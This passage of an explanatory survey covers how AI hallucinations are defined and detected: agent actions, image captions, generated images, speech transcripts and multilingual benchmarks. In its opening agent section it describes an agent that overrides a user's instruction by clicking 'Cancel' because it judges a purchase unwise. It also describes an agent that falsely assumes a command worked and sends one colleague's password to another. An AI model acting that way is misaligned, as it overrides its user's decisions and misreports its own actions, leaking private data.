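An agent acts as well as writes, so a detector has to identify what the agent assumes in each action. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has fields for the card number and security code, but its only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes that it will click the Submit button and tries to click an element called "submit-btn".

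Both the sentence and the click imply that the page has a Submit button, but it doesn't. The agent hallucinated even though the user made the same mistake, because the page overrides the instructions in this setting and the agent could see the page. An agent that said there was no Submit button and asked whether to click "Confirm Payment" would not have hallucinated.

Liu and colleagues separate such false beliefs from bad planning and ignored instructions. An agent plans badly if it knows which buttons exist but clicks "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number. If it understands the page but clicks "Cancel" because it thinks the purchase unwise, it has ignored its instructions. These failures can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that misread the labels might also click "Cancel". A detector would need to see the agent's written reasoning as well as the click, and that reasoning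 may not reflect why the agent acted.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, counting an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the instructions, to the record of earlier steps or to what the agent can currently observe. Ignoring an instruction can therefore count as hallucination, but the paper treats poor planning and ignorance of how a website works as separate kinds of error.

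One of their cases contains both ignorance and hallucination. An agent has to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open the chat with Mark but gets the command wrong because it doesn't know how the interface works, which is an ordinary error. It then hallucinates that the command worked, although the page still shows the chat with Mike, and sends Mark's password to Mike.

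Agents rarely fail the same way twice, which makes their failures hard to study. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze each task just before the critical decision and gave every model the same instructions, history and view of the page. An LLM judge, o4-mini, then classified each model's next action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. An action is incomplete if the model keeps looking for a missing button without inventing it or reporting that it is missing.

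| Model | All situations | Impossible goals | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0% | 45.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8% | 41.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the shares of actions that were hallucinated. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current agents are much more capable. Zhang and colleagues also chose decisions where agents tended to hallucinate, so, as with the texts in the Alibaba study, the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The payment form belongs with the impossible goals, where the user asks for something that the page doesn't offer. The pop-up column less clearly measures hallucination, since an agent that clicks on an advertisement may just be distracted.

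Some of the other cases would not count as hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' definition either. In one, an agent asks a colleague for a list of the people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organized it. The answer is not in the agent's instructions or history. DeepSeek's chat model replied that Engineering did, and the judge marked this as a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the claim is unknown, like the invented population of Freedonia, so the reply would not be a hallucination. MIRAGE-Bench's rule is more useful here, because the colleague may act on the answer before anyone can check it.

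The judge is also a source of error. On 160 sample actions, o4-mini chose the same class as human annotators 76% of the time, and two other judges agreed with the annotators about as often. With that much disagreement, the gap of less than two points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to show which hallucinates less.

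## Images, video and speech

A person or a model has to interpret a photo before a program can check a caption against it, whereas it can compare a summary with its source document directly because both are text. Many benchmarks rely on human labels for this interpretation, and no set of labels covers everything in a picture. If the labels for a kitchen photo list only an oven and a sink, a program can't use them to check whether a caption is right to mention a tea towel.

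Interpretation also takes outside knowledge, which blurs the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) describe a model that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. They call this a factual error, but they call a description of apples as peaches unfaithful to the image. Yet a reader has to know what the Louvre looks like to spot the first error and what peaches look like to spot the second.

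### Counting objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR:

> CHAIR_i = objects mentioned but absent ÷ all objects mentioned

A second version, CHAIR_s, is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photo has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR_i is 0.33. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to captions written by people, while a caption that didn't mention a bench scored only 0.54.

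CHAIR covers the 80 categories of object that annotators labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of photos. A list of synonyms matches words to these categories, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in either the photo's labels or its human-written captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources made the hallucination rate too high.

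Even both sources together can miss a real object. Suppose a photo shows a man and a dog on a couch behind a coffee table. The labels omit the table because the MSCOCO category is "dining table", and no caption writer mentioned it. A model then writes, "A man and his dog sit on a couch by a table." The program matches "table" to "dining table", finds no such object in either source and calculates 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, although everything in the model's caption is real. If the model had invented a lamp instead of mentioning the table, the score would have been 0 ÷ 3 = 0%, because lamps are not among the 80 categories.

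Ji and colleagues distinguish objects that are definitely absent from those that nobody can verify from the image. CHAIR counts both as hallucinated.

Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions in the main 2018 test mentioned an object that was not in the image. The captioning systems tested are long obsolete, but the measure is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Descriptions of this kind probably mention many things outside the 80 categories. Longer descriptions also have more chances to include at least one absent object, so CHAIR_s partly measures length.

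### Yes-or-no questions

POPE, a 2023 benchmark, consists of questions about whether a particular object is in an image, which avoids the need to find objects in free text. The usual version has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photos, three about labelled objects and three about unlabelled ones. The unlabelled objects may be chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection, or because they often appear with the objects in the photo. A question about a missing knife is harder for a photo of a fork and a plate than for a photo of a beach.

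POPE treats every unlabelled object as absent. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked the labels and found that 1.7% of the supposedly absent objects were present. The original annotators had missed people behind glass and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. The opposite error was more common, as 9.3% of the supposedly present objects were not in the images. More cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

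The corrected labels changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, compared with 44% for the larger one. When a label wrongly lists a scooter as a motorcycle, a model gains a point for saying "yes" and misses one for correctly saying "no". Many of these models were right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of question, so POPE leaves little room to measure further progress.

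### Expectations and misread images

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly for at least two reasons. It may misread the image, or it may rely on its language prior, meaning what its training text makes likely, even though the image shows something else. *HallusionBench* (2023) tries to separate these causes with 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and famous illusions. It also includes edited images. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, some of its questions depend on the image, while in others the image supplements general knowledge.

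Suppose a chart of mountain heights shows Everest as taller than K2, and an edited copy swaps their heights. A model that names Everest as the tallest on both charts has probably relied on memory. If it also makes mistakes on a chart of invented mountains, it is probably misreading the bars. One wrong answer about one chart would not distinguish between these explanations.

Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar pattern in captions. One model described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", but the image showed no fork. A program given only the preceding words predicted "fork", while one given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the preceding words made likely.

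This makes it harder to detect hallucinations from a model's confidence. Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues fed descriptions back into the model that wrote them, but without the image (*Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, 2025). The probabilities of the words with and without the image had an average correlation of 0.74. Some of that correlation comes from grammar, since "of" is easy to predict after "a plate". But a high probability may also reflect familiar phrasing rather than anything in the picture. Still, simple classifiers trained on the probabilities were nearly as accurate as the model's own yes-or-no checks.

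The question can also mislead a model, for instance by mentioning an object that isn't in the image. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* that the internal mechanisms behind such errors differ between models. This may be one reason why a probe that works on one model often doesn't work on another.

### SHEEP and the SHROOM-Visions competition

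*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* describes SHEEP, a set of 20,000 responses to questions about images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five models produced 18,400 of them. People wrote the other 1,600, with deliberate errors, so that the benchmark would not become outdated along with the models. Three annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each response and gave each span one of five labels.

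| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention | The response mentions a dog, but the image has none |
| Mischaracterization | A blue shirt becomes green |
| OCR problem (misread text) | A "STOP" sign becomes "SHOP" |
| Miscounting | Two people become three |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above |

Annotators flag claims that go beyond the image, even if they might be true. They should flag "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless the image makes his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class. "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the image shows him packing up his office next to a termination notice. Hedges such as "it looks like" aren't errors, but annotators still judge the claim that follows, so they could flag "It looks like Thailand".

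One French item shows how much annotators can disagree about the extent of an error. The question asks what the black sheep is doing, and the model replies that it is grazing. All three annotators marked the sheep as invented, so the question presumably had a false premise. But one marked four stretches totaling 90 characters, another marked two totaling 111, and the third marked the whole 168-character response.

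Annotator agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model responses and 0.57 for the human-written ones. The writers were told to make mistakes that an annotator could spot without searching the web, which probably explains part of the difference.

*SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7% of the English training responses contain at least one hallucinated span, even though most individual annotators marked nothing in a given response. The rate is this high because the released labels combine the marks of all three annotators. A majority rule would lower it. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found that 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters had been marked by only one annotator. They also found that some statements labeled as hallucinations were correct about where a photo was taken. An annotator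 who doesn't recognize a place may think the model is guessing.

The 2026 competition SHROOM-Visions used SHEEP to compare detectors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 623 submissions from 27 teams. Detectors estimated the probability that each character belonged to a hallucination. The first score is the correlation between these probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The second is a stricter version that also requires the right label. The third, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark 20 characters, the detector marks 30 and 15 characters are marked by both, the IoU is 15 ÷ 35, or 0.43.

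| Language | Leading team | Correlation | Correlation with label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | TÜRKSAT | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| French | vroom-vroom | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Italian | vroom-vroom | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Chinese | vroom-vroom | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

These scores are low partly because the annotators disagree. On the models' English responses, two annotators' marks had an average IoU of only 0.35. The ranking is also uncertain. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the English test set, TÜRKSAT placed anywhere from first to tenth.

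A detector that marks nothing scores 0.16 in English and 0.26 in Chinese, since it gets full credit for every response in which the annotators also marked nothing. The Chinese test set has more of these responses, which may account for its higher scores.

Some detectors used only text, not the images. One of them, from the team L1cache, still reached a correlation of 0.37 in English. It must have learned which kinds of phrase tend to be hallucinated. That helps in the competition, but such a detector could not identify when a caption that is right for one photo is wrong for another.

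Ehsan and colleagues' vroom-vroom system used five models to mark errors and kept the characters that at least two of them had flagged. Requiring three votes lowered all its scores in the competition, as expected when one annotator's mark is enough for a character to count as hallucinated. The system was better at finding misread text and wrong counts than at finding invented content and mischaracterizations.

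### Images that require cultural knowledge

Recognizing an object may depend on knowing the place it comes from. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) introduces M2CQA, a benchmark built from images of 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each of its 9,990 items has an image, one true statement and two plausible false ones. For a photo of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements are that it is a ceremonial sword and that it is a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately as true or false.

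The study's main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate, which counts only the images whose true statement the model accepted:

> rate = (A − B) ÷ A

A is the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and B is the share for which it also rejects both false ones. If a model accepts the true statement for 80 of 100 images and also rejects both false ones for 60 of them, its rate is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. The table gives the rate when models answered only "true" or "false", with A in brackets.

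| Model | English | Standard Arabic | Egyptian and Levantine Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% (93%) | 14% (88%) | 17% (88%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19% (94%) | 30% (93%) | 32% (93%) |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% (94%) | 14% (74%) | 15% (71%) |
| AIN | 14% (93%) | 55% (95%) | 79% (97%) |

All four models did worst in the dialects, although the images were the same. Some of the extra errors may come from the wording, since GPT-4.1 translated the dialect statements. Of the two models with extra training on Arabic, Fanar-Oryx rejected more of the true statements, while AIN accepted nearly all of them but also accepted 40% of the false ones in Standard Arabic and 62% in the dialects.

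Mousi and colleagues interpret the rate as measuring errors a model makes after recognizing what is in the image, though they warn that excessive caution can lower it. AIN's result shows a weakness in this interpretation, because a tendency to agree can also raise the rate. A model that always answered "true" would accept every true statement without using the images, and its rate would be 100%.

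Asking for an explanation after the answer lowered the rate or left it unchanged for all four models. Asking for reasoning first often raised it, to 66% for AIN in Standard Arabic. Mousi and colleagues call this effect consistent, but Gemma-3-27B did best with reasoning first in every language.

One example also leaves the reference unclear. The statement is that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in the biryani in the photo. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the statement when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but rejected the statement because its reasoning described the spice as more typical of South and East Asia. The benchmark counts the rejection as an error because the spice is visible, but the photo can't confirm the half of the statement about Middle Eastern cooking.

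### Generated images

When a model creates an image, the user's prompt becomes the reference. Chen and colleagues define a hallucination, for both captions and generated images, as any inconsistency with either the input or established world knowledge. Taken literally, this means that if a user asks for a blue banana, a picture of either a blue or a yellow one is a hallucination, because the blue banana conflicts with world knowledge and the yellow one conflicts with the prompt.

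The definition needs a rule for cases where the prompt conflicts with world knowledge. If the prompt takes precedence and asks for a blue banana, a blue banana is correct and a yellow one is a hallucination. World knowledge can still be the standard for details the prompt doesn't specify. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a generated laser beam fails to bend as it enters glass. That would be a serious error in a physics textbook, but perhaps not on an album cover.

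An image model has to invent most of what it draws. The prompt for the blue banana, for example, doesn't mention the grain of the table or the light from the window. As with stories, a detector should therefore flag only contradictions of the prompt, such as a triangular clock when the user asked for an oval one.

Invented detail is much more dangerous when people rely on an image as a record. Few people will mind if a program sharpens a holiday photo and makes up some of the grass. Azachi and colleagues cite earlier research in which deep learning produced realistic medical images with fabricated structures. A doctor who sees an invented nodule might order an unnecessary biopsy. The reference here is the patient's body, but the program has only the scanner's measurements. Several images may fit those measurements, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a nodule is real.

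Artificial X-rays for a textbook don't depict a particular patient, so they only have to be medically plausible. But a model may still draw an abdomen when the user asked for lungs, as in another of Chen and colleagues' examples. They point out that researchers mostly evaluate synthetic medical images with general measures of image quality, which can miss such errors. Cultural accuracy must also be checked separately, and ImageEval 2026's *Second Call for Participation* includes it in a competition on Arabic-language images.

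### Timing, silence and transcripts

A description of a video can mention only real objects and events but still get their order wrong. Suppose a doorbell camera records a courier who rings the bell and then leaves a parcel. A caption that says the courier left the parcel before ringing would pass a check of the objects. The detector also needs the time of each event and a limit on how large a timing error to allow. An error of one second hardly matters in a summary of a football match, but it could reverse the order in which a driver braked and a light changed.

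The model may also have received only part of the recording. If it receives one frame per second, it could miss the moment a ball touches the line. A claim that the ball touched the line would then be true of the recording but unsupported by the frames the model received. The sound can also conflict with the picture. If a narrator says "the red car" while the screen shows a blue one, the correct word is "red" in a transcript and "blue" in a description of the scene.

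In speech recognition, a model may produce words where nobody spoke. It might fill a pause with "Thanks for watching", for example, because that phrase is common in online videos. The usual measure of accuracy doesn't single out such inventions:

> word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

If a model adds a ten-word threat during a pause in a 1,000-word interview, the word error rate rises by one percentage point. Ten misspelled names would have the same effect. The rate can't be calculated for a silent recording, because the reference transcript has no words and the formula would divide by zero. A better check for invented speech is to compare the time of each transcribed word with the parts of the recording that contain a voice, although quiet speech could cause false alarms. The check also needs an exception for sound labels in captions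 for deaf viewers, such as "door slams", because they don't transcribe speech.

The right reference also depends on the purpose of the transcript. Suppose a witness says, "Um, I, I did not, I mean, I did see him." A court may need all 11 words because the hesitation could matter. A television caption could reasonably shorten them to "I did see him." That caption has an error rate of 64% against the verbatim transcript because it omits seven words. If the caption is the reference, the verbatim transcript has seven added words and an error rate of 175%, even though the witness said those words too.

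A third version, "I did not see him", reverses the witness's meaning. Its error rate against the verbatim transcript is 55%, lower than the correct short caption's, because it keeps one more of the original words. Against the short caption, its error rate is 25%. A detector for edited captions therefore has to allow the removal of hesitations and false starts, and check separately that the meaning is unchanged.

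## Judging the same kind of answer in different languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. In this case the model itself did worse in Hindi and Bengali. But a detector can also score equally good answers differently across languages, for instance if it doesn't recognize the Bengali spelling of Mertzon or if the Bengali Wikipedia it checks against doesn't mention the county. Studies that compare languages have to separate the model's errors from the detector's, and most have only partly done so.

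### Names and scoring rules

Programs that grade short answers often just check whether the model's reply contains the reference answer. Datta and colleagues used this method on questions they had translated from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When they checked a sample by hand, the program's grades were right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% of the time in the other languages. If most of the errors were correct answers marked wrong, the hallucination rate outside English would look higher than it is.

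Converting every name to Latin letters doesn't solve the problem. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) found that five automatic schemes reproduced the human Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of names in Hindi and Marathi. People also sometimes disagree about the right form. In an example from *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a translator rendered the name of a racing car, "Black Beauty", using the South Azerbaijani words for "black" and "beauty", but the annotator who reviewed the translation wanted the English sounds spelled out.

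A grader can accept several forms of a name. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), scores rose when every alternative name listed in the Wikidata database counted as correct. The instructions for one LLM judge in *XHotpotQA* (2026) allow minor differences in transliteration. But a grader that ignores one-letter differences would also accept "Iran" for "Iraq".

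The translated question may be wrong too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a maths problem in which the translation had changed "Tuesday" to "Thursday". Most models inferred the intended question, but a model that took the translation literally would have been marked wrong.

*BHRAM-IL* (2025) shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues tested 14 open models on 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more correct answers. The main score, which requires an exact match on short factual questions, averaged 0.23. A second score accepted near matches in spelling and compared any reply in the wrong language with the reference answer in the language of the reply. It averaged 0.385 for the same replies.

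If a user asks in Hindi for the capital of France and the model replies "Paris" in Latin letters, the reply gets zero on the main score and full marks on the second. Terdalkar and colleagues call this a "language hallucination" and count it separately from factual errors. Liu and colleagues' definition wouldn't count it as a hallucination, because the claim is true, though a user who reads only Hindi still can't use it.

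The change was largest where models often switched language. On general questions about technology and the internet, 46% of replies were in the wrong language, and the score rose from 0.09 to 0.51. The second score relaxed two rules at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from each. Near matching could also count wrong answers as correct, since "1947" and "1948" share three of their four characters. Terdalkar and colleagues found true-or-false questions the easiest, but the average scores on them were between 0.45 and 0.59 depending on the subject, about what guessing would get.

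### Claims and encyclopedias

Longer answers need a different method. FActScore checks an answer claim by claim and reports the share of claims that are supported, with an optional penalty for answers with very few claims. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, applied it to biographies of 485 well-known people, written in 19 languages by six open models. A small language model, Mistral-7B, split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table groups the languages by how much web text they have. Low-resource languages, such as Tamil and Swahili, have the least.

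| Languages | Own-language prompt and Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | English prompt and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| High-resource | 58.5% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Medium-resource | 47.8% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Low-resource | 44.4% | 47.6% | 56.9% |

The first two columns give scores for the same biographies. For medium-resource languages such as Hindi and Persian, checking a translation of the biography against the English Wikipedia raised the score by more than 13 points. Many of the claims that seemed unsupported were probably just missing from the shorter article in the original language. Mistral-7B may also have worked less well outside English. It often translated the claims into English without being told to, and would then have had to compare an English claim with a Hindi article.

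Wikipedia's coverage varies widely by language. *FactNet* (2026), a collection of facts linked to Wikipedia in 316 languages, draws 84.3% of its fact mentions from the 71 languages with at least 100,000 articles and 2.9% from the 151 languages with fewer than 10,000. *Multi-FAct* (2024) links the larger errors of non-English references to their shorter articles, and finds that combining several Wikipedias reduces the gap with English. A combined reference needs a rule for handling conflicts, though, because two editions may give different dates for the same battle.

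Some of the differences in the table may be noise. For English, the first two columns use the same prompt and the same encyclopedia, so they should match, but the scores differ by 1.5 points and the average number of claims per biography is 103 in one and 82 in the other. When Chataigner and colleagues checked English Wikipedia articles against themselves, the scores were usually between 90% and 100%, rather than always 100%.

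### Detectors trained in another language

Datta and colleagues also trained probes to detect errors from the activations of four open models. For questions about capitals, one kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English. When they trained it only on English and tested it on Bengali and Urdu, the figure fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, little better than chance. Probes trained on all five languages together did about as well in each language as probes trained on that language alone, at roughly 0.7. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples in the target language but can still use the English ones.

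Their main finding is that detectors' performance drops less than the models' accuracy in low-resource languages. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali, while the AUROC of probes trained in each language fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74. This comparison slightly favors the detectors, because a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5, while accuracy can fall to zero. On multiple-choice humanities questions, where guessing gets 25%, accuracy fell from 66% to about 42% and AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.62. Both lost around 60% of their advantage over chance, so the finding doesn't hold for every task.

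*MultiHaluDet* (2026), another detector that reads activations, also did worse in languages with less training data. It scored above 98 out of 100 in English on one benchmark and about 96 in French, but did less well in Bangla (Bengali) and worst in Amharic.

LLM judges show a milder version of the same decline. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) translated English answers and dialogue summaries into Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text: a wrong entity, a wrong relation such as a reversed cause, or a whole unsupported statement. The judges saw the original and the edited text and had to name the type of error.

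| Judge and task | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 88.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 80.2% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Mistral-7B, answers | 65.5% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 56.1% | 51.4% | 50.2% | 46.8% |

Accuracy fell about as much from answers to summaries as it did from English to Hindi. The type of error made more difference than either the task or the language. In English summaries, GPT-4o identified 90.1% of the wrong entities but only 67.6% of the unsupported statements.

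These scores are weak evidence of how well the judges would detect hallucinations in use. In this test, a judge is given the correct text and told that the other version contains an error. GPT-4o probably also had an advantage because it wrote the errors. In Hindi and Turkish, inserting an error often broke the grammar, especially for relation errors, and annotators rejected those items. The remaining errors may therefore be easier or harder to detect than the English ones.

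### Mu-SHROOM

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in 14 languages that drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. For each language, the organizers read Wikipedia pages and wrote a factual question about each. They collected answers from 38 open models and chose ones that seemed to contain hallucinations. Annotators compared each answer with Wikipedia and marked the fewest characters they would have to change or delete to make it correct.

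Like the later SHROOM-Visions, the competition scored detectors by IoU and by the correlation between their probabilities and the annotators' marks. The main score, IoU, treated a character as hallucinated only if more than half of the annotators had marked it. The table shows the average IoU across all teams and the winner's IoU for six of the languages.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Average IoU | Winner's IoU |
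|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Hindi had the second-highest average score and English ranked eleventh, whereas Hindi was the hardest of the four languages in Halluverse-M3. Hindi's high average doesn't mean that hallucinations are easier to detect in Hindi, because the scores partly reflect which questions and answers the organizers chose. Around 75% of the Hindi items had no equivalent in the other languages. The number of teams also varied, from 21 in Catalan to 41 in English.

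Part of the low agreement in English, Spanish and Chinese comes from the formula. It takes each character that at least one annotator marked, calculates the share of annotators who marked it, and averages those shares. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.33 with three annotators but 0.1 with ten, and these three languages had more annotators than the rest. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated agreement with fewer annotators, it rose, but not enough to explain the whole difference. They also found that annotators disagreed about where a hallucination begins and ends.

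Disagreement among annotators only partly explains why detectors struggle. Czech annotators agreed with each other far more than English ones did, yet the teams did worse in Czech than in English. For individual answers, the correlation between annotator agreement and a detector's IoU ranged from 0.16 to 0.37, depending on the language.

The choice of score also matters. The winning system in Spanish had the highest IoU but a correlation of only 0.01, so it marked roughly the right text, but its probabilities were almost no help in predicting which characters annotators disagreed on. Finding good evidence improved both scores. A randomly chosen submission that used retrieved documents had about a 70% chance of a higher IoU than one that didn't.

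In some languages, fluency errors are more common than factual ones. In a separate random sample of 100 Basque outputs, the organizers counted 68 fluency errors and 46 factual errors, compared with 1 fluency error and 57 factual errors in French. A detector for Basque therefore needs a rule for sentences that are too garbled to be true or false.

### Correcting the detector's count

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tried to measure hallucination in 30 languages with an imperfect detector. They machine-translated FAVA, an English collection of about 30,000 training texts with artificial errors, into all 30 languages. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label each token of an answer, using a Wikipedia article as the reference. A single detector trained on all the languages usually did better than separate detectors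 for each language.

For the mFAVA test set, GPT-4 wrote answers in each language, inserted errors and marked where they were. In five languages, people also marked the errors without seeing GPT-4's labels. The table gives the multilingual detector's F1 score against each set of labels.

| Language | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 |
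| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 |

The texts are the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the labels. GPT-4 also produced the training errors, and the detector seems to have learned how GPT-4 inserts and marks errors as well as how to find them. Even the scores in the human column may be slightly too high, because where five people had labelled the same text, the researchers kept the labels of the person who agreed most with GPT-4. The errors weren't always realistic either, since annotators thought 46.5% of them were unlikely to fool a reader.

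Obaid ul Islam and colleagues didn't need a very accurate detector, because they planned to correct for its mistakes:

> estimated rate = (P × H) ÷ (R × N) × 100%

H is the number of tokens the detector flags, N is the total number of tokens, and P and R are the detector's precision and recall in that language. Suppose a detector flags 1,200 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. About 1,200 × 0.6 = 720 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Since the detector finds only 80% of hallucinated tokens, the true number should be about 720 ÷ 0.8 = 900. The estimated rate is 9%, compared with 12% before the correction.

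The estimate depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, so GPT-4's labels could still give a good estimate even though F1 scores measured against them are too high. The researchers tested this with three models in the five languages that had human labels. Estimates based on GPT-4's labels and those based on human labels had a correlation of 0.83.

That test leaves out a more serious problem, which is that precision depends on the base rate. GPT-4 filled the test texts with errors, whereas ordinary answers presumably contain far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Its precision is 89% on a test set where half the tokens are hallucinated. In a language where the true rate is 5%, it would flag 1,350 of 10,000 tokens, and the formula would give a rate of 15%. If the true rate were 20% in another language, it would flag 2,400,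 and the formula would give about 27%. The formula would therefore shrink a fourfold difference between the languages to less than twofold.

A correction that uses the false-alarm rate (the share of sound tokens wrongly flagged) avoids this problem, as long as that rate is the same in the test and in use:

> estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first language this gives (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 5%, which is correct.

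### Do models hallucinate more in low-resource languages?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues applied their formula to answers from 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found no link between a language's hallucination rate (the share of tokens that are hallucinated) and its digital footprint, measured by its share of web text and its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled best, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total.

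Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached the opposite conclusion using the MultiWikiQHalluA dataset. They tested five models on questions about Wikipedia passages that contained the answers, and a small detector for each language labelled the tokens. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B: tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: answers | Cogito-Llama-70B: tokens | Cogito-Llama-70B: answers |
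|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15% | 19% |

The "tokens" columns give the share of tokens flagged, and the "answers" columns give the share of answers with at least one flagged token. Chataigner and colleagues found a similar pattern in the biographies they studied, where claims in low-resource languages had less support under all three set-ups.

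Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the Icelandic rate is far above the English one for both the smallest and the largest model. The tasks differ more. Thoresen and Smart tested whether models could read a passage, while the other two studies tested what models could recall. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, and their list leans heavily towards Americans. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew separate articles from each language's Wikipedia and kept only fairly long ones that many people had edited. If the Sindhi articles they kept were mostly about famous subjects, the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones.

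The detectors could also bias the results in opposite directions. The mFAVA correction can shrink real differences between languages, while Thoresen and Smart applied no correction, so a detector with more false alarms in Icelandic could create a difference that isn't real. They acknowledge this risk and report detector accuracy only for Danish and German. Those two detectors were about equally accurate on artificial errors, so detector error is a less likely explanation for the gap between Danish and German than for the Icelandic figures.

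Inflection might add to the Icelandic problem. Correct answers in the training data appear word for word in the passage, but a natural Icelandic answer may need a different case ending. A detector trained only on such word-for-word answers might flag the different ending as an error.

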